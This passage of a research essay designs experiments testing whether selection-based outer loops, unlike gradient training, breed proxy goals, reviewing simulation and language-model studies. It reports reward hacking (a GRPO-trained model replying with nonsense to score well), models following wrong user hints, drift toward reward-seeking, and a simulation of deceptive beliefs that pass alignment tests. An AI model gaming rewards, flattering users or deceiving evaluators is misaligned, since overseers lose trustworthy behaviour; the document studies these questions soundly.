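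Brown and Young explain these effects with a model in which training raises the value of the current goal's features only until the goal is attractive enough. Suppose, as a simplification, that a goal is attractive enough when the values of its color and shape add up to 2, and that all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a blue diamond gives blue and diamond a value of 1 each. When training switches to a red diamond, diamond already has a value of 1, so training adds only 0.5 each to red and diamond. The agent now values the red diamond at 2 and the blue diamond at 2.5, so it still prefers the old goal even though it passes its current training perfectly.

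In Brown and Young's full model, features differ in how easily agents learn them. A version that used only the last training stage predicted choices much worse than the full model, but one that left out the order of the stages predicted them almost as well. Brown and Young trained each sequence from only one random start and used one kind of network, so the general pattern is better supported than the result for any particular pair of goals.

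The change reading predicts that old goals survive a change, and these agents' goals did. The results are less informative about the default reading because, in the runs that showed these effects, the old goal never appeared during the second stage, so the reward did nothing to discourage agents from wanting it. A nested simulation could put the old food in the changed world, penalize agents for eating it, and measure how much further training it takes for the preference to disappear.

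Children can also inherit what a parent learned. In *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments*, de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026) evolved the bodies of simulated soft robots while each robot learned how to move. Some children started with their parent's learned controller, and others with a mutated copy of the controller their parent was born with.

On rough ground, inheriting learned controllers helped robots however much the ground changed between generations. When the required direction of travel reversed every generation, inheriting them hurt, because each child started with a controller trained to go the wrong way. Adding a sensor that showed the correct direction made the learned controllers useful again, and after a few generations the inherited controllers worked in both directions.

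The researchers measured distance traveled, not goals. But their result suggests adding a condition for the change reading in which agents receive a signal, such as a different sky color, that indicates which foods they are facing. If the signal appeared in both worlds during evolution and agents still go wrong, a lack of information is a less likely explanation.

### How fast the world changes

An experimenter also has to choose a schedule for changing the environment. *Big Brains and Changing Environments* (2026) compares a sudden switch from one season to four after 200 generations with a gradual change that adds a season every 100 generations. Both schedules end with four seasons, so any lasting difference between the populations comes from how the seasons were added. The study measures brain size and task performance, but the same schedules would work for studying goals.

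The speed of environmental change can affect how much agents learn. In *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms in embodied agents*, Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina (2023) evolved the learning rule of agents that judged foods made of several ingredients. Each ingredient had a positive or negative value, and at every step the values had some probability of switching to another set.

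In agents that stayed still and only predicted each food's value, the evolved learning rate rose as switches became more frequent, then fell, eventually to zero. When switches are rare, slow learning is enough and is less affected by noise. When switches are more frequent, agents need to learn faster. When switches are very frequent, agents can't keep up, so they do best by staying near the average of the two sets of values. The evolved learning rate also fell as feedback became noisier.

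These switches happened within lifetimes, so they don't directly show what changes between generations would do. In a second experiment, agents moved around and ate food, and their learning rate fell as switches became more common, without rising first. The researchers suggest these agents may have had too little data, or lives too short, for the initial rise to appear.

If an experiment lets the learning rule evolve, fast environmental change can push the learning rate to zero. Newborns then no longer learn, and the fresh-learner test becomes a frozen test, which may go unnoticed. The experimenter should either hold the learning rule constant or report how fast the agents learn in every condition.

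The moving agents also show that inferring goals from one part of a network can be misleading. In some of them, the part that judged food rated good food as bad and poison as good. The part that controlled movement had evolved to head for food with a bad rating, so these agents ate as well as the others. An experimenter who looked only at the ratings would have wrongly concluded that they wanted poison.

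### Rewards that follow the world

An outer loop could avoid some mismatches by passing on a reward that keeps changing. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, tested this in a simulated ecosystem where creatures can collect useless coins, which takes time away from eating plants and reproducing. Bailey gave coins the same reward weight as food, 0.3, and trained the creatures until they collected coins eagerly. In an initial experiment, a supply of 30 coins or fewer every ten seconds did no harm, but 50 or more always wiped out the population.

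Bailey then raised the supply steadily past that level, at a slower and a faster rate. Combining the two rates, and leaving out runs in which the creatures' bodies also evolved, the results were:

| What could adapt | Populations that survived |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 |
| The policy, through continued learning | 0 of 20 |
| The policy and the inherited reward | 18 of 22 |

Continued learning delayed extinction but did not prevent it. At the faster rate, populations lasted about 7,900 simulated seconds on average, compared with about 5,000 with a fixed policy. The creatures all share one network, so a newborn starts with everything the population has learned. The middle row is therefore closer to a deployed model that keeps training than to a learner that starts from scratch.

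In the third condition, rewards changed only at births. A mother compared what she had earned from each source with an inherited expectation for her age. If she had earned more than expected from coins, her child inherited a slightly higher coin reward, and if less, a slightly lower one. On its own, this rule only encourages children to do what their mother did. Selection corrected this, because creatures that collected too many coins had fewer young, and the coin reward fell to about 0.03 or 0.04.

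The populations with a fixed policy fit the change reading well. They kept collecting nearly all the coins, as they had learned to, until they died out. The populations that kept learning are a less clear case. Bailey notes that they would have earned a *higher* reward under the original reward function by collecting fewer coins and eating more, but they didn't discover this in time. They failed partly because they didn't learn a better policy, so their failure doesn't prove that the reward itself was fatal.

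The results give the default reading little support, because Bailey chose the coin reward by hand. In another experiment, creatures that had never seen coins began with a coin reward close to zero, and it stayed there after coins appeared. When Bailey instead introduced "vitamins", which gave energy and made reproduction more likely, the reward for them rose to its maximum.

Updating rewards did not always prevent extinction. When picking up a coin did severe harm and the supply rose quickly, all 12 populations died out before their rewards could adjust. When bodies evolved too and the coins were harmless, all 12 populations died out under the faster rise in supply. Under the slower rise, 9 of 12 survived, in some cases by becoming small, short-lived and numerous enough to collect nearly all the coins without starving. A defender of the success reading could cite that outcome as support,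 though those creatures still spent their time collecting useless coins.

In the vitamin experiments, populations that began with a reward of 0.3 for both food and coins came to depend on vitamins. Their food reward fell to 0.13 when the vitamins were strong and 0.04 when they were weak. Adapting to this change may also have left the creatures worse prepared for the next one, which could be tested by taking the vitamins away afterward.

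## Swap selection for gradients

The phrase "evolution versus gradient descent" covers two differences. One is the rule for making updates. The other is the difference that Pope emphasizes, that evolution shapes a learning process while gradient descent shapes the network that acts. If simulated evolution produced proxy goals and ordinary AI training didn't, either difference could be the cause. An experimenter can separate them by building the two missing combinations as well:

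| What the outer loop changes | Selection: copy the best, mutate, discard the rest | Gradients: calculate how each number affects the score |
|---|---|---|
| An inherited reward function, from which each agent learns | Simulated evolution | Meta-gradients |
| Policy weights, which determine behavior directly | Neuroevolution | Ordinary AI training |

All four cells use the same world and fitness score. The percentages below are invented and represent the share of runs that end in a mismatch, in a world where the faithful goal would have produced higher fitness than any proxy.

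| Simulated evolution | Meta-gradients | Neuroevolution | Ordinary training | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 15% | 10% | The level reading: it matters what the outer loop changes |
| 80% | 15% | 75% | 10% | Selection itself produces proxies, whatever it acts on |
| 80% | 75% | 80% | 75% | The default reading |
| 80% | 15% | 10% | 10% | Proxies need selection and an inherited reward together |

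The last pattern would weaken Pope's explanation but support his conclusion. Shaping a learning process would not be enough to cause a mismatch, yet we could still infer little about ordinary AI training from human history. Low rates in all four cells would count against the default reading.

Ordinary training often scores a policy after every action, while evolution scores whole lifetimes. The experimenter should give every cell one score per lifetime. Otherwise the rows will also differ in the frequency of feedback, which Simplicia thinks is what matters. The experimenter should also run both the frozen test and the fresh-learner test wherever the agents can learn.

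### Meta-gradients, step by step

A meta-gradient is an outer-loop update that comes from differentiating the result of a lifetime with respect to what the agent inherited. For a reward function, it works like this:

1. Give a newborn the current reward function.
2. Let it learn, and record every update to its policy.
3. Measure the fitness of the policy it ends up with.
4. Work backward through the record to find how a small change to each number in the reward would have changed the updates, and so the fitness.
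5. Nudge the reward's numbers in the direction that raises fitness, and start again with a new newborn.

MAML does the same thing with starting weights in place of a reward.

A small version of the sweet-food model illustrates step 4. Suppose the reward gives $u$ for sweetness and $v$ for nourishment, where $u$ and $v$ both start at zero. The agent has one preference number, $\theta$, and eats sweet food with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, which is one half when $\theta$ is 0. One round of learning sets $\theta$ to the average reward for sweet food minus the average reward for plain food. In the ancestral world, sweet food nourishes 80 percentage points more often than plain food, so $\theta = u + 0.8v$.

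Near $\theta = 0$, raising $\theta$ by a small amount raises the chance of eating sweet food by a quarter of that amount, and each switch from plain to sweet adds 0.8 nourishing meals. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{dF}{du} = 0.8 \times \tfrac14 \times 1 = 0.20 \qquad\qquad \frac{dF}{dv} = 0.8 \times \tfrac14 \times 0.8 = 0.16$$

where $F$ is the chance that a later meal nourishes. So the outer loop raises both weights, and sweetness a little faster. In the changed world the same calculation gives −0.10 for sweetness and +0.04 for nourishment. The nourishment weight gets a push upward in both worlds, and it gets the larger push once more than about 22 percent of lives take place in the changed one.

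Agents from this cell may therefore inherit a mixture of goals, which selection between two ready-made rewards can't produce. The choice tests need enough trials to detect a partial preference for sweetness. The experimenter should also give the finished reward to new learners that use a different learning rule.

Working backward through a long life takes a lot of memory, so programmers often stop the calculation early. This shortcut can change which reward wins. With lives of 100 meals, the nourishment reward beats the sweetness reward once about 17 percent of lives are changed. If the outer loop counts only the first 20 meals of each life, the threshold rises to about 67 percent, because an agent with the nourishment reward spends all 20 finding out which food is better. An experimenter could easily attribute the resulting proxies to gradients when the shortcut produced them.

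### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy sits somewhere between the two columns. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used a simple version to train language models:

1. Make several copies of the network and add small random numbers to every weight in each copy.
2. Run each copy on the task and record its score.
3. Rescale the scores so that they average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1.
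4. Multiply each copy's random numbers by its rescaled score, and average the results over all the copies.
5. Move the original network a small step in that direction, and throw the copies away.

Suppose an agent has one weight, its liking for sweet food. One copy gets +1 and finds 60 nourishing meals, while another gets −1 and finds 40. The rescaled scores are +1 and −1, so the average in step 4 is (1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1)) / 2 = 1, and the weight goes up. With enough copies, these updates follow a gradient without anyone calculating it.

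Evolution strategies follow the gradient of the average score of all the altered copies of a network. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which Joel Lehman and colleagues trained a network of nearly 167,000 weights with an evolution strategy and also with a method that estimates the gradient at a single point. The evolution strategy produced networks that were more robust to changes in their weights.

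The number of copies also matters, because the noise in such an update, relative to its size, grows in proportion to the number of weights divided by the number of copies (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026, *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining Through Model Sharding*). Thirty copies would give a decent update to a reward function with two numbers but a very noisy one to a policy with 10,000 weights, so the rows could differ through noise alone. But Qiu and colleagues needed only 30 copies to improve models with billions of weights. They suspect that only a few directions of change matter in a language model that has already learned a great deal. That may not hold for a simulated forager starting from random weights.

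### When selection behaves like gradient descent

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that a simple form of selection is gradient descent with noise added. Their procedure uses a single network:

1. Calculate the network's loss $U$, the number that training tries to lower.
2. Add a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight.
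3. Keep the mutated network if the loss has not risen. If it has risen by $\Delta U$, keep the mutated network with probability $e^{-\beta \Delta U}$, and otherwise go back to the old one.
4. Repeat.

The number $\beta$ sets how strict the test is. When the mutations are small, each weight $x_i$ changes according to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial U}{\partial x_i} + \text{noise}$$

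which, apart from the noise, is gradient descent with a learning rate of $\beta\sigma^2/2$. The reason is fairly simple. Random mutations raise the loss as often as they lower it, but step 3 rejects some of those that raise it, and rejects more of them where the slope is steeper. The surviving mutations lean downhill on average. Under the strictest rule, which never accepts a rise, a network with one weight moves downhill by about $0.4\sigma$ per attempt.

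Whitelam and colleagues checked this on a network with 7,489 weights. The average of 100 evolved networks was almost identical to the network that gradient descent produced.

The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the network, so it should also apply to the numbers in an inherited reward, if each setting of those numbers has a fixed fitness. Luck within a lifetime breaks that condition, though averaging over many lives nearly restores it. So with small mutations, the two columns should agree on average in both rows. This is strong evidence against the idea that blind mutation alone explains why evolution produced proxies.

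Selection may still give different results from gradient descent. Large mutations break the correspondence between the two, and so do more complicated schemes in which networks interact or change their structure. The occasional large mutations in Kanagawa and Doya's forager simulation could have this effect. Individual runs also vary widely around the average. If a mismatch appears only in runs far enough from the average, selection could produce more mismatches than gradient descent even when the average network is the same.

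### The sweet-food agents in four cells

Agents in the top row inherit either the sweetness reward or the nourishment reward, as before. Those in the bottom row inherit a fixed habit and never learn. One habit is to eat only sweet food. The other is to eat ten meals of each food and then stay with whichever nourished more, which needs a memory but no change to the weights. Over 100 meals, an agent with the sweet habit gets 90 nourishing meals in the ancestral world and 30 in the changed one. An agent with the sampling habit gets 82 and 66.

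The selection column keeps the earlier copying errors, at 1 percent per bit, with 1 bit for the sweet options and 10 for the faithful ones. In the gradient column, the outer loop makes no copies. It adjusts the probability that a newborn receives each option, raising whichever has the higher average fitness. The winners are:

| Share of lives in the changed world | Selection on rewards | Gradients on rewards | Selection on habits | Gradients on habits |
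|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Sweetness | Sweetness | Eat sweet | Eat sweet |
| 25% | Sweetness | Nourishment | Eat sweet | Sample first |
| 40% | Nourishment | Nourishment | Sample first | Sample first |

At 10 percent, all four cells produce the proxy, but only because it earns more fitness there.

At 25 percent, the columns differ because of copying errors, so the difference isn't evidence that selection breeds proxies. The nourishment reward earns more meals there, 78.0 to 74.5, but that lead of about 5 percent is smaller than the 9.5 percent handicap from copying errors. If the error rate falls to 0.1 percent, the faithful option wins in all four cells. The design should include this extra run, which takes little compute.

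The rows agree in every line only because the agents in the bottom row have a memory. Without memory, their only possible habits would be eating sweet food or eating plain food, and eating sweet food does better until about 67 percent of lives are changed. With 40 percent of lives changed, agents that inherit a policy would then go wrong while agents that inherit a reward would not, which is the opposite of what the level reading predicts.

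### What each method does with a rare behavior

Selection and gradients differ more when the better option starts out rare. In the sweet-food calculations, selection raises the log-odds of the fitter type by the same amount in every generation, however rare that type is. Reinforcement learning on a policy doesn't work that way, because the policy has to produce a behavior before training can reinforce it.

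*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an equation for this, borrowed from population genetics. If a language model shows some behavior in a fraction $\pi$ of its answers, and the reward for that behavior is $g$ standard deviations higher than for the alternatives, the behavior's log-odds $L$ change at roughly the rate

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, \pi(1-\pi)$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant for the training method. The team behind Beam fitted that constant to one training run. They found that a behavior's frequency before reinforcement learning, combined with its advantage under the reward, predicted its later course better than the frequency alone.

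The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ is tiny when $\pi$ is. Suppose selection and gradients each raise the log-odds by 0.1 per step when half of the agents, or half of the answers, show the better behavior. If $g$ stays constant, the number of steps needed to reach one half is:

| Starting share | Selection | Policy gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 33 |
| 1% | 46 | 270 |
| 0.1% | 69 | about 2,500 |

If a faithful behavior starts at a frequency of one in a thousand, gradients would appear to fail in any run of a few hundred steps. Selection could also fail, because a population of 1,000 could lose its only carrier by chance. The experimenter should start every condition from the same mixture of behaviors, and run the comparison both with the faithful behavior common and with it rare.

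Evolution strategies avoid part of this difficulty because they change the network itself and don't depend on it finding the right action by chance. Qiu and colleagues compared the methods on puzzles that involve combining several given numbers to make a target number. The smallest model they tried solved 0.1 percent of the puzzles before training. With the same number of training examples, two standard reinforcement learning methods raised this to between 0.3 and 0.5 percent, and the evolution strategy raised it to 14.4 percent.

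### Reward hacking under evolution strategies

Qiu and colleagues also claim that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designer didn't intend. They trained a 7-billion-weight language model to give short answers. The reward depended only on how close the answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer, so a wrong answer scored as well as a correct one of the same length.

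One experiment compared the evolution strategy with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces the ones that beat the group's average. GRPO sometimes trained the model to reply with a few nonsense symbols, but a strong enough penalty for drifting from the original model stopped this. The evolution strategy earned a similar reward without this penalty and never produced the nonsense in four runs at each of two settings.

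Their explanation is that an evolution strategy averages scores over the cloud of copies. Suppose a nonsense reply scores 100, but only one slightly altered copy in twenty still produces it and the others score 0. A sensible short answer scores 80 in every copy. A method that scores only the original network favors the nonsense. An evolution strategy favors the sensible answer, because its average is 80 and the nonsense averages 5. Qiu and colleagues add that GRPO adds randomness at every word, which gives a hack more chances to turn up. They say there is still no direct evidence for their broader account, in which noise in the weights smooths out a jagged reward.

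One task and one model are weak evidence. Still, the comparison does show two update methods reaching similar scores with different behavior, which is a difference between columns in the bottom row. It doesn't show that selection favors good goals, because the cloud favors whatever survives small changes. In the sweet-food model, copying errors spoil fewer sweetness rewards than nourishment rewards, so the same effect protects the sweetness proxy.

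### Adding selection to learners that already use gradients

Hubinger's 2019 list of proposed experiments includes one in which an agent learns in *episodes*, separate rounds of a task, and can take an action in one episode that raises its reward in the next. Ordinary training credits an action only with the reward from its own episode, so the agent should ignore this opportunity. Hubinger suggested measuring whether it does, then adding population-based training, which selects among many learners. Several safety proposals depend on agents that care only about the current episode.

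A reader used an imaginary training scheme to explain why selection might matter. After each episode, the program scrambles the agent's network if the agent failed and leaves it alone if it succeeded. Over many episodes, this tends to leave an agent that does well in future episodes, even though each score covers only one episode. The reader doubted that this counts as a failure of inner alignment, because the agent ends up doing what the scheme selects for.

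*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a closely related experiment. At each step, an agent either cooperates or defects. Compared with defecting, cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point on the next step. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −½. The learning rule counted only the current reward, so the agent was supposed to defect.

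Without an outer loop, agents trained by the same learning rule almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then trained populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents side by side and added an outer loop. Every $T$ learning steps, the program replaced the worst-scoring fifth of the agents with copies of the best fifth and randomly changed the learning rates. Large populations often learned to cooperate, especially when $T$ was small, although the reward and the learning rule had not changed.

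To find out whether selection was responsible, they replaced it with an outer loop that follows an estimated gradient of the total reward over the interval. Agents still cooperated, but only when the interval was longer than one step. Much of the effect therefore comes from scoring agents over a longer period, which either kind of outer loop can do.

Selection produced cooperation even at an interval of one step, which Krueger and colleagues explain with a five-agent example. At first, all five cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns ½, so the program copies it over a second agent. On the next step, the second agent also earns ½, because it still benefits from the cooperation of the agent it replaced, while the original defector earns −½. The program then copies the second agent over the first and the cycle repeats, so there are never more than two defectors.

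This isn't unique to selection either. A learner with no outer loop, which estimated each action's value by averaging past rewards, settled on cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, but only from a specially chosen starting point.

Rotating the agents among copies of the world reduced cooperation to nearly its normal level, because agents no longer benefited from their own earlier choices. The same remedy failed in a toy news recommender. Selection made the recommender more accurate and also changed its simulated users' interests further and faster, which makes users easier to predict.

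Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop to an inner one, so their study doesn't fill the four cells, but it does show that the cells need the same interval between updates. It also complicates the word "mismatch", because the selected agents served the outer loop's score better than their own learning rule did. A biologist would call that adaptation, while a developer who wanted short-sighted agents would call it a fault.

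Ordinary AI development already mixes selection with gradients. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes training loops that run many instances of one model, keep those whose actions earn a reward, and drop the rest. Customers do something similar when they give the next job to the instance that completed the last one.

### Which traits gradient training spreads

An experimenter who wants to compare the four cells needs a measure that works in all of them. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, suggest one from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. If $T$ is the average level of some trait, then over one update

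$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

Here $s$ is how much of the trait an individual has, and $\omega$ is how much more common that individual becomes. The covariance measures whether individuals with more of the trait spread more. The other term covers changes in the trait itself, such as copying errors.

In the sweet-food model, $\omega$ is an agent's number of offspring divided by the average. When half the agents carry the sweetness reward, their $\omega$ is 89.2 / 85.6, or 1.042. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.042 − 0.5 = 0.021, so their share rises from 50 to 52.1 percent in one generation. For a language model, the "individuals" are possible answers, and $\omega$ is an answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before.

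Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from a user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. Guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, so a weak model gains by trusting such hints. The Price equation closely tracked the rise in following hints.

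This is a clear example of gradients producing a proxy in the bottom row. The equation's success here isn't specific to gradients. Its derivation uses only the change in each answer's probability, so it holds for any update that reweights existing answers. It can measure how strongly a proxy spreads in each cell, but it can't predict which cell will favor one.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a joint paper with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to make such predictions. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. A toy model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar result, in which enough variety in the training can make reward-seeking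 reasoning dominate, however rare it is at the start.

If the sweet-food world were one of a hundred, each with a different taste marking the nourishing food, an agent would need either a hundred separate habits or the single goal of finding nourishment. This variety would remove the narrow proxies, but it wouldn't stop an agent from pursuing an offspring counter, because that works in every world.

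Evidence from language models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 sided more with its grader as reinforcement learning went on. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways to tell why the results differed. Training copies of one model for equally long, some on ten kinds of task and others on a thousand, would test whether task variety is the reason.

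## Cost, errors, and why few such experiments have been run

In the sweet-food calculations, the effect of one feature often depended on another, so the most informative experiment would test all four in combination. A full plan might use these settings:

- **Bandwidth:** newborns inherit a reward function with 2, 10 or 100 weights, or a complete set of starting weights for their network.
- **Lifetime:** 0, 20,000, 80,000 or 300,000 learning steps, for an average of 100,000.
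- **Environment:** the foods never change, or they change in one generation in twenty, or in one in four.
- **Outer rule:** selection or gradients.

This makes 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 96 settings. Running each one ten times from different random starts (*seeds*) makes 960 runs. With 128 agents and 500 generations, an average run takes 128 × 500 × 100,000 = 6.4 billion steps, and the whole plan takes about 6.1 trillion.

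### Machine time

Several groups have rewritten game worlds so that both the game and the learning run on a single graphics processor (GPU). Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *Craftax*, did this for a survival game, and Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, did it for Atari games. Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026), in *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, had AI coding agents do the rewriting. Kanagawa and Doya's forager simulation also runs on one GPU. The plan would take very different amounts of time at these published speeds:

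| What the researchers trained | Steps per second | Time for 6.1 trillion steps on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, Karten and colleagues | 35.5 million | 2 days |
| Survival game, Matthews and colleagues | about 280,000 | 8 months |
| Trading-card game, Karten and colleagues | 153,000 | 15 months |
| Foragers, Kanagawa and Doya | about 36,000 | 5 years |
| Atari games, Delfosse and colleagues | at least 28,000 | at most 7 years |

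The foragers are the best guide to speed, because each of the 130 to 150 agents had its own network and learned separately. In the games, one shared network usually learns from many copies of the world, which is much faster. At the foragers' speed, the plan needs about 47,000 GPU-hours, or about a month on 64 GPUs. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $94,000.

Gradient runs will take more compute than selection runs, because the program has to work backward through each life. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), Zheng, Oh and colleagues used meta-gradients to train a reward function over lives that could include thousands of policy updates. They couldn't work back through that many, so they stopped after a fixed number and trained a second network to estimate the score for the rest of the life. They found this estimate crucial for rewards whose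 benefits come much later. If half the runs use gradients and each takes three times as long as a selection run, the whole plan takes twice as long as it would with selection runs alone.

Writing the simulator is cheap by comparison. Karten and colleagues paid between 5 cents and $6 per world for the coding agents' work. The main risk is a mistake that nobody notices. When an agent rewriting a physics simulation could check only whole episodes, it still had not found faults such as a force with the wrong sign after 42 attempts. When it also had tests for each component, it succeeded in five attempts. A similar mistake in the code that tracks a forager's energy could make the wrong food nourishing.

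Testing goals adds very little computation. Raising 100 newborns for 100,000 steps each in a changed world takes 10 million steps, less than 0.2 percent of an average run.

An experimenter with less money could cut the plan in several ways:

| Plan | Runs | Steps | GPU time at the foragers' speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full plan | 960 | 6.1 trillion | 5.4 years |
| Three seeds instead of ten | 288 | 1.8 trillion | 1.6 years |
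| No 300,000-step lives | 720 | 1.5 trillion | 1.3 years |
| One feature at a time | 100 | 0.56 trillion | 6 months |

Leaving out the longest lives saves three quarters of the computing, but those lives are the most like a human's. Even they would contain only 1/4,000 of the 1.2 billion updates that Pope estimates for a human brain, if each step counted as one update.

Changing one feature at a time from a baseline saves the most runs but also leaves out the most. An agent's behavior can be set directly only if the outer loop passes on a complete set of weights and the agent does not learn. If the baseline is a learner with an inherited reward function, that takes two changes, so this plan includes neither neuroevolution nor ordinary AI training. It could also miss the effect of lifetime. In the sweet-food model without copying errors, if one life in a hundred is spent in the changed world,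 the nourishment reward loses when lives last 50 meals and wins when they last 5,000. If the world never changes, it loses at both lengths, so changing only lifetime from that baseline would not reveal the effect.

Using fewer seeds hurts comparisons between features less than it hurts the estimate for any single setting. In the full plan, each outer rule has 480 runs, so chance would typically shift its mismatch rate by about 2 percentage points. A single setting has 10 runs, so chance can easily shift its rate by 16 points.

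### Errors and how they show

The outer loop may not have finished its search when a run ends. Fitness that is still rising is a clear sign of this, but level fitness doesn't prove the search is over, because a population can keep one reward for hundreds of generations before a rare mutation produces a better one. A stronger check is to start some runs with the proxy reward and others with the faithful one, and see whether they end with the same reward.

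In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) started simulated populations at sizes from 128 to 8,192 agents. All of them reached similar sizes within about 50,000 steps.

Failure to converge is a particular concern for the largest specifications. If selection keeps one agent in eight and copies it whole, it can add at most 1,500 bits in 500 generations, or 0.15 bits per weight in a network with 10,000 weights. Mismatches in those runs might only show that selection had too few generations.

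Conditions can also differ in ways the experimenter didn't intend. Kanagawa and Doya shrank their arena to make food denser, but this also made the average life about 19 times as long, so either change could explain a difference in the evolved rewards. One warning sign is a gap in skill or fitness between conditions before the environment changes. Another is unequal computing, which Bejjani and colleagues handled well. Their larger worlds gave more consistent results, but this might have happened only because a large world averages over many small ones. So they compared 4 large worlds with 16 medium and 64 small ones, keeping the total area and the total number of founders equal. A long-distance foraging strategy evolved in every large world, but many of the small populations died out, so averaging alone didn't explain the advantage of size.

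With too few runs, chance can look like a finding. If none of three runs ends in a mismatch, the true rate could still be as high as 63 percent, since even at that rate all three would avoid a mismatch about 5 percent of the time. If none of ten runs does, the limit falls to 26 percent. Counting agents instead of runs hides this problem. In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) evolved tiny controllers that steer a simulated bacterium toward food, with 2,048 lineages in each run but only three runs per condition. Shkolnikov points out that lineages in a run share a world and a random sequence, so the real sample size is three. In one condition, the populations spent 44, 53 and 5 percent of their time near food, so the average of 34 percent describes none of them.

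Rerunning a simulation with the same seed may not reproduce its result. Bejjani and colleagues found that small rounding differences on GPUs grow over a run until the same seed gives a different outcome. The experimenter should therefore save the final agents as well as the code.

The last error is to choose the prediction after seeing the result. Shkolnikov's first world was meant to show controllers learning to steer by their senses. Instead, the controllers evolved a constant backward push that used no senses and, combined with a built-in guidance signal, kept the body just inside the food zone. Shkolnikov reports this and redesigned the world so that the trick no longer worked. Such a redesign is reasonable for showing that steering can evolve, but it would bias a count of how often proxies appear. The same error can occur in the analysis. If an experimenter tests 96 settings against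 a 5 percent threshold, about five will pass by chance. To prevent both problems, the experimenter can publish a table of predictions before the first run, with a number in each cell, and report every redesign.

### How far a toy result should move a reader

Suppose the experiment runs well and mismatches turn out to be common even among agents that never learn. Suppose also that the default reading gave this result a probability of 0.9 and the level reading gave it 0.3. Someone who thought the two readings equally likely should now give the default reading

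$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 75\%$$

But this assumes that simulated foragers behave enough like the systems in dispute for the result to matter. If there is only a half chance of that, and an irrelevant simulation would give the same result with probability 0.6 whichever reading is true, the probabilities move closer together:

- default reading: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75
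- level reading: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.45

The reader's probability should then rise from 50 percent to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.45) = 62.5 percent. If mismatches nearly vanish instead, it should fall to about 31 percent.

Running more seeds doesn't remove this discount. Even if the result were certain under the default reading and impossible under the level reading, a half chance of relevance would leave the reader only 73 percent confident in the default reading. In the original example, raising the chance of relevance from 0.5 to 0.8 increases that confidence from 62.5 to 70 percent. So once a result is reasonably clear, the experimenter should spend the remaining money on making the simulation more like the disputed case, for instance with agents that can represent fitness, rather than on more seeds.

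### Studies that came close

Most parts of the experiment already exist in separate studies. In the table below, a study counts as measuring goals if it compared agents' choices in situations where different goals call for different actions.

| Study | Learning within a life? | Which of the four features varied | Measured goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Yes | Lifetime and environment together | No |
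| Lange and Sprekeler | Yes, through memory | Lifetime and environment (how varied and how complex the tasks are) | No |
| Palm and colleagues | Yes | Bandwidth | No |
| *Breaching the Bottleneck* | Yes | Bandwidth within a life | No |
| Kanagawa and Doya | Yes | Environment | No, only the inherited reward |
| Zheng and colleagues | Yes | Environment | No, only scores |
| Giannakakis and colleagues | Yes | Environment | Partly: food ratings and movement |
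| Bailey | Yes | Environment | Partly: coins collected |
| de Bruin and colleagues | Yes | Environment, and what children inherit | No |
| Krueger and colleagues | Yes | Outer rule, and the interval between its updates | Partly: one choice |
| Whitelam and colleagues | No | Outer rule | No |
| Langosco and colleagues | No | Environment | Yes |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | No | Environment, and the training rule | Yes |
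| Shkolnikov | No | Environment | Partly: which signal controllers followed |

None of these studies put learners inside an outer loop, varied the features in combination and also ran a full set of choice tests. Zheng and colleagues came close to the meta-gradient part of the plan. They gave the learned reward function to new kinds of learner and to worlds that worked differently, and it still helped, while policies copied from earlier agents did not transfer well. They did not test whether the new learners pursued the intended goal or something correlated with it.

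Two more studies that came close to being such experiments drew attention in 2026. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates AI models that hold sets of "beliefs". Each belief consists of two numbers, one for how good it makes the model look on an alignment test and one for how much good it does. Models that look better leave more copies. A belief is deceptive if it makes the model look good but does harm.

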